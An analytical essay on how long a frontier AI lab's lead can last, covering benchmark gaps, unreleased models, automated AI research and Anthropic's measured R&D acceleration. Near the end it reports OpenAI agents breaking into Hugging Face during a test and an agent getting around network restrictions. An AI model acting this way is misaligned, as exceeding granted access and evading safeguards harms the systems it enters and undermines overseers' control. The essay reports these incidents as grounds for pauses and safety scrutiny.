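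The index doesn't match the first part of that prediction. OpenAI led almost continuously from August 2025 to June 2026, a period when it should have been short of suitable machines, and its GPT-6 Astra took first place in September 2026. Perhaps OpenAI's methods made up for its hardware, or reasoning training improved models more than extra size did.

It is too early to test the longer gap, which Nesov expected to open only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, after Astra's release. OpenAI's leading entries also include its expensive "Pro" models, which it doesn't have to run for every user. Its standard GPT-5.5 scored 158.6, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7's 156.3 at the time, but by a smaller margin.

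### What public benchmarks miss

Published benchmarks can make a trailing lab look closer to the leader than it is, because developers can tune a model to familiar tests. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. On CAISI's own set of tests, it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI estimated one capability level θ for each model and one difficulty level δ for each question. It assumed that the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when the question's difficulty equals the model's capability. CAISI gave equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

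Most of the gap came from a few difficult tests:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 96% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

The puzzles and the programming test were not public, so DeepSeek could not easily have trained on them. Another explanation besides tuning is that GPT-5.5 was already near the maximum on the science and mathematics tests, so those tests could not show a large gap. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it is unlikely to have picked them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

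Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its four-month figure. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers optimise more for public benchmarks. An outside tester can also make the gap look too large. AISI says its results probably understate what the open models can do, since it didn't try to adapt its setup to them.

If the true lag is eight months instead of four, the gap in effective compute is 4.9x rather than 2.2x, which is still well short of the tenfold difference in spending.

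### Models that labs hold back

If the leading lab waits longer than its rival to release a finished model, release dates understate its lead by the difference between the two delays. For example, if the leader waits six months and the rival waits one, the true lead is five months longer than the gap between their release dates.

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Grok 4 matched o3's index score in July 2025, about 12 weeks after the release but six and a half months after the announcement. At 10.7x annual growth in effective compute, the 12-week lag corresponds to a 1.7x difference and the longer lag to 3.7x. OpenAI may have improved o3 between announcement and release, in which case the longer lag overstates its lead.

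GPT-4 had an even longer delay, with its year at the top of the index starting about seven months after OpenAI finished training it. That wait included safety testing and other work that rivals also have to do, so only part of it counts as extra lead.

The two known release delays, of about four and seven months, are too few to give a typical figure. Competition pushes labs to release models quickly, but a lab worried about misuse or copying may keep its best model private.

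A lag can also be measured only after a rival has caught up, so a lab could have a two-year lead today without anyone knowing its length yet. In April 2026, AISI's tests showed some of their largest jumps in hacking ability, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI warns that its four-to-seven-month estimate can't predict how long open models will take to match them.

### Leads of three years or more

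A three-year lead would be far larger than any measured so far between frontier AI labs. If effective compute grows 10.7x a year, a lab with that lead would have about 1,200x more of it than its rivals. GPT-5.5 Pro came out about three years after GPT-4 and scored 35 points higher, so a lab with a three-year lead in April 2026 would have been competing against models like the original GPT-4.

Longer leads have occurred in other technologies. In an online discussion of technologies and projects at least three years ahead of their competitors, one participant thought that even a rival with unlimited money would need more than three years to copy Google's search engine and the computers behind it. Another said that a few specialists in computational topology, the mathematics behind some large mapping systems, had kept a lead of over ten years and had published almost nothing about their methods.

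These examples don't show how often such leads happen. People were asked only for successes, so nobody listed the many technologies that competitors copied within a year. The claim about topology is also hard to check because outsiders can't see how far ahead a secret project is. The person who made the claim admitted this is a general problem with judging such leads.

In other cases, a long lead mostly meant that few others were trying. The United States has long been ahead in landing people on the Moon, but other countries had little reason to compete once the race with the Soviet Union ended. Stealth aircraft are similar, according to one participant, because rivals never invested heavily in them and better radar has made them less useful. Some commercial databases are far more efficient than free ones, which another participant attributed to careful engineering, not secret technology.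 Frontier AI labs, by contrast, are all spending billions on closely related goals.

Xerox's research centre PARC is a closer comparison, because its advantage depended on both ideas and hardware. In the 1970s and early 1980s, its researchers invented Ethernet and the computer desktop, and Xerox spent heavily to give each researcher a personal computer before ordinary businesses could buy one. The ideas spread to other companies. The hardware advantage ended when manufacturers made personal computers in such large numbers that PARC could no longer give its researchers better machines than the public could buy.

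## Whether automated research could make a lead last

The best argument that a lead could last for years is that a lab's models could do part of its research, so a stronger model would help the lab find the next improvement sooner. A secret method alone gives its owner a fixed edge, which shrinks as rivals improve or learn the method.

### A faster pace instead of a fixed edge

Suppose that both labs increase their training compute 3.55x a year and that the rival's methods improve 3x, so the rival's effective compute grows 10.7x. The leader's models help with research, and its methods improve 9x a year, so its effective compute grows 32x. If the leader starts with a 2.5x edge, the formula for labs growing at different speeds gives, in years,

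T(t) = ln 2.5 / ln 10.7 + t × (ln 32 / ln 10.7 − 1) = 0.387 + 0.464 t

The lead starts at 4.6 months and grows by about 5.6 months a year. After two years it is almost 16 months, and the original 2.5x method accounts for less than a third of it.

The lead's growth depends only on the ratio of the two labs' speeds, measured on a log scale. A leader that moves 1.5 times as fast as its rival gains half a year of lead every year, and one that moves twice as fast gains a full year.

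The example assumes that nothing leaks. If the rival instead learned each method six months after the leader first used it, both labs' methods would end up improving 9x a year. The lead would settle at 3.8 months, compared with 2.8 months when both improved 3x a year.

The example also assumes that the rival never speeds up, which is harder to defend. The leader's research got faster because its models became good enough to help, so the rival's research should get faster too when its models reach the same level. If that happens 4.6 months later, the rival follows the same path 4.6 months behind, and the lead in months doesn't grow. Only the gap in effective compute grows, from 2.5x to 3.8x, because 4.6 months of research now produces more progress.

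The lead lengthens only if the rival gets less out of an equally good model. This could happen if the rival has fewer chips to run AI researchers on, or if it takes longer to reorganise its work around them. The lead could also shorten, because a rival can buy access to the leader's model and speed up its research before it has an equally good model of its own.

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel asked why the lab with the best coding model had no lasting advantage if these models made researchers so much more productive. Amodei replied that the advantage was growing but had been too small to notice. He guessed that coding models sped up overall progress by 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier, and expected the figure to keep rising. He also said that several companies had coding models, and that Anthropic couldn't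 fully stop competitors from using its models.

Each year, a 5% difference in pace would add less than three weeks to a lead, and a 20% difference would add 2.4 months. Neither would be noticeable among labs that overtake each other about every seven weeks.

Patel also mentioned a study in which experienced programmers felt faster with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei answered that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and that it saw the results every few months when it launched a model.

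### When research feeds on itself

The leader's pace could also keep rising. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider AI systems that can do every part of AI research. A lab with such systems could soon run many more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Eth and Davidson ask whether progress would then get faster and faster without any new chips, a scenario they call a software intelligence explosion.

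Whether automated research could make a lead last depends on the returns to research, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Each time software efficiency doubles, the lab can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Suppose they do twice as much work. If the returns are 2, the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as much work, because the easiest ideas are gone, so the larger workforce finishes it in about 0.7 times as long. If the returns are 0.8, the next doubling takes about 2.4 times as much work and 1.2 times as long. Progress speeds up when the returns are above 1 and slows down when they are below it.

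If software and research effort have both grown steadily, the returns equal the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson measured effort by the number of human researchers and found that software had probably grown faster, which would put the returns above 1. One of their examples is image recognition, where the computing needed to run a model at a given accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017.

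The result can depend on whether research effort is measured by staff or by chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that frontier labs' staff grows 2–3x a year and their stock of chips about 3.3x. If software improves 3x a year, the returns are between 1 and 1.6 measured against staff, but only about 0.9 measured against chips. Whitfill and colleagues' figure for OpenAI, measured against experimental compute, is also just under 1, at 0.95. If software improves 10x a year, the returns are well above 1 whether measured against staff or chips.

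A software intelligence explosion could widen the leader's advantage in software efficiency without lengthening its lead in months. Suppose the returns to software research are 2 and the first doubling takes three months, so the next three take 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 months. If the rival starts just over five months after the leader, the leader has already doubled its software efficiency twice. Two and a half months later, the leader is at 16x and the rival hasn't finished its first doubling. The lead is still five months, but the efficiency gap has grown from 4x to more than 8x.

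### Why compute may hold research back

Eth and Davidson discuss two obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. A fixed number of chips limits how many experiments a lab can run at once, and each new generation of models may take months to train. The chip limit matters a lot today because labs already use most of their research compute for experiments.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also let experiments and training runs use less compute, so both could keep getting faster. Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in 2024, in the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that no bottleneck seemed large enough to stop the acceleration. Eth and Davidson's reply is weaker if the most valuable methods show their advantage only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues also report an inconclusive attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute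 for experimental compute.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes a middle position, assuming that researchers and experimental compute matter about equally. If so, software progress speeds up by the square root of the gain in researchers' productivity, so researchers must become four times as productive for software to improve twice as fast, as in the example where the leader's methods improve 9x a year instead of 3x.

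If compute and human work can't substitute for each other at all, the limit is stricter. One example, from a discussion under a post by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, is a researcher who spends half their time on work other than coding. If that work can't go any faster, even instant coding only doubles the researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues dispute his own model of the gain from faster coding.

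Human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of research than others, which could produce temporary "growth spurts". Suppose a training run's cost is split evenly between two processes and AI makes one of them almost free. The run then costs about half as much, and AI can't reduce the cost much further until it can improve the other process. A growth spurt could therefore give the leading lab an advantage worth a hardware generation, but that advantage would then fade like any other fixed advantage.

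Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration by multiplying three quantities: the returns to research, the effect of more capable models on research effort, and the effect of better software on model capability. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. They calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for this to happen. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

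If each point raises research productivity by 9%, a gain of 14 points a year raises it about 3.3x a year, less than the 7x needed for AI progress to accelerate on its own. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that this acceleration hasn't started, but that the gain per point has been increasing and could cross the threshold soon.

### The evidence from inside Anthropic

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. The share also doesn't show how much faster the research went, because steps Claude didn't lead could still have set the pace.

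METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with access to results from unreleased models, data on training and compute, and staff interviews. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3x to 3x, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the speed-up was 1.9x, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x.

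METR is confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause the speed-up. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but that METR didn't think these factors could explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up, mostly by helping human researchers rather than working alone.

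Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, a rival with an equally good model wouldn't get the full speed-up without those details, so the leader may keep some of its advantage.

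METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this because its view changed several times during the assessment.

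Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise no change in the trend. The faster trend is visible in the scores of three stronger models that Anthropic hadn't released. They finished training in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

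The table shows how much the lead would grow under several estimates of the speed-up, assuming that the rival keeps the old pace and learns nothing from the leader. Mowshowitz cites the forecast by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher.

| Estimate | Leader's pace compared with its old pace | Lead gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, for August 2025 | 1.05x | 0.6 months |
| Amodei, for February 2026 | 1.15–1.2x | 1.8–2.4 months |
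| Greenblatt, forecast for 2026 | 1.15–1.3x | 1.8–3.6 months |
| METR, for October 2026 | 1.9x (1.5–2.8x) | 11 months (6–22) |

*This reference's own arithmetic. It treats each estimate as a speed-up in overall progress.*

If OpenAI had stayed at its old pace, Anthropic would have gained about seven months on it between October 2025 and June 2026. That would probably have put Anthropic ahead, but in June its best public model only roughly matched an OpenAI model that was seven weeks old. Either OpenAI sped up too, or Anthropic made much of its gain in models it hadn't released. METR studied only Anthropic, so it can't tell which happened from its data.

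Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal polls, those using the strongest internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. METR (2026) made a similar criticism in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

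Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks a gain of about 10x in researchers' productivity is plausible. She reasons that if overall progress doubled without faster growth in compute, software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Productivity has to rise by the square of that speedup, so it would be four to nine times higher. She then raises the estimate to account for the easy ideas that the faster research has already used up.

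Cotra's figure also fits the growth rates used here. With a tenfold gain in productivity, software would improve about 3.2 times as fast, or 32x a year instead of 3x. Combined with 3.55x growth in training compute, that gives twice the old pace. But Cotra started from METR's doubling, so her calculation shows only that a tenfold gain is consistent with it.

Data from other companies point to slower progress on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate the length of research tasks that AI can do. Between June and October, the length of OpenAI's internal tasks that its models could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam used little data from Anthropic because it had published less detail, so his findings don't directly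 contradict METR's.

METR's findings also don't show that Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining acceleration has been crossed. Past that threshold, progress keeps getting faster even if staff and compute stop growing, but Anthropic's compute was still growing. A one-time doubling of the pace would increase a leader's advantage, but the pace would keep rising only if each better model added more to research than the last.

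### Policies that depend on a lead

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the threshold is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Rodriguez writes that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

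Anthropic said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says the models may already have passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic later said in its stock-market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has.

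Whether Anthropic would stop at such a point depends partly on its rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic can't easily tell whether that condition is met because it can't see its rivals' unreleased models. It had no lead on public scores in June 2026, although its internal models may have been ahead by October. The condition also makes a pause least likely when the race is closest.

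OpenAI paused some training in 2026 because of security incidents. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

After another incident on 20 September, in which an agent got around network restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had released that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by late November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

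A two-week pause gives up relatively little of a lead. A rival growing 10.7x a year adds about 10% to its effective compute in that time, or 20% if it is moving twice as fast. The September pause may have given up more, because models need tools to do research. A lab that relies on its best models for research can't switch them off without slowing its search for new methods.

### Whether a few months would be enough

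METR took 11 weeks to complete a safety assessment of one question about one company, and it was still unsure about important parts of the answer. Eleven weeks is more than half of the 4.6-month lead that a 2.5x edge gives against a fast-growing rival. Over about the same period, Anthropic finished training at least two new models.

If every lab progressed twice as fast, the same 2.5x edge would last 2.3 months, less time than METR needed. Rodriguez worries about the same effect inside a single lab, because each model that speeds up research leaves less time to check the next one before it starts helping too.

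A lab can do some safety work in a few months, such as testing a finished model or adding monitoring. OpenAI took about that long, roughly two months, to release a successor after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. A lab can also prepare in advance. McCandlish says Anthropic arranged METR's review earlier in the year because it expected progress to accelerate. But a few months is far less than the one to two years that Aschenbrenner considered a reasonable margin.

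Labs could get more time by slowing down together, since no lab would then have to give up its lead. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a verifiable global way to slow or pause frontier development, according to The Next Web. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace again in September. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed.

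An agreement like this would need a way to measure progress in models that labs haven't released. OpenAI published figures showing how the perplexity of its base models had changed over time, and Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI suggested using this measure to help pace development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It could reveal pre-training improvements before a release, but it would miss gains from later stages such as reinforcement learning.
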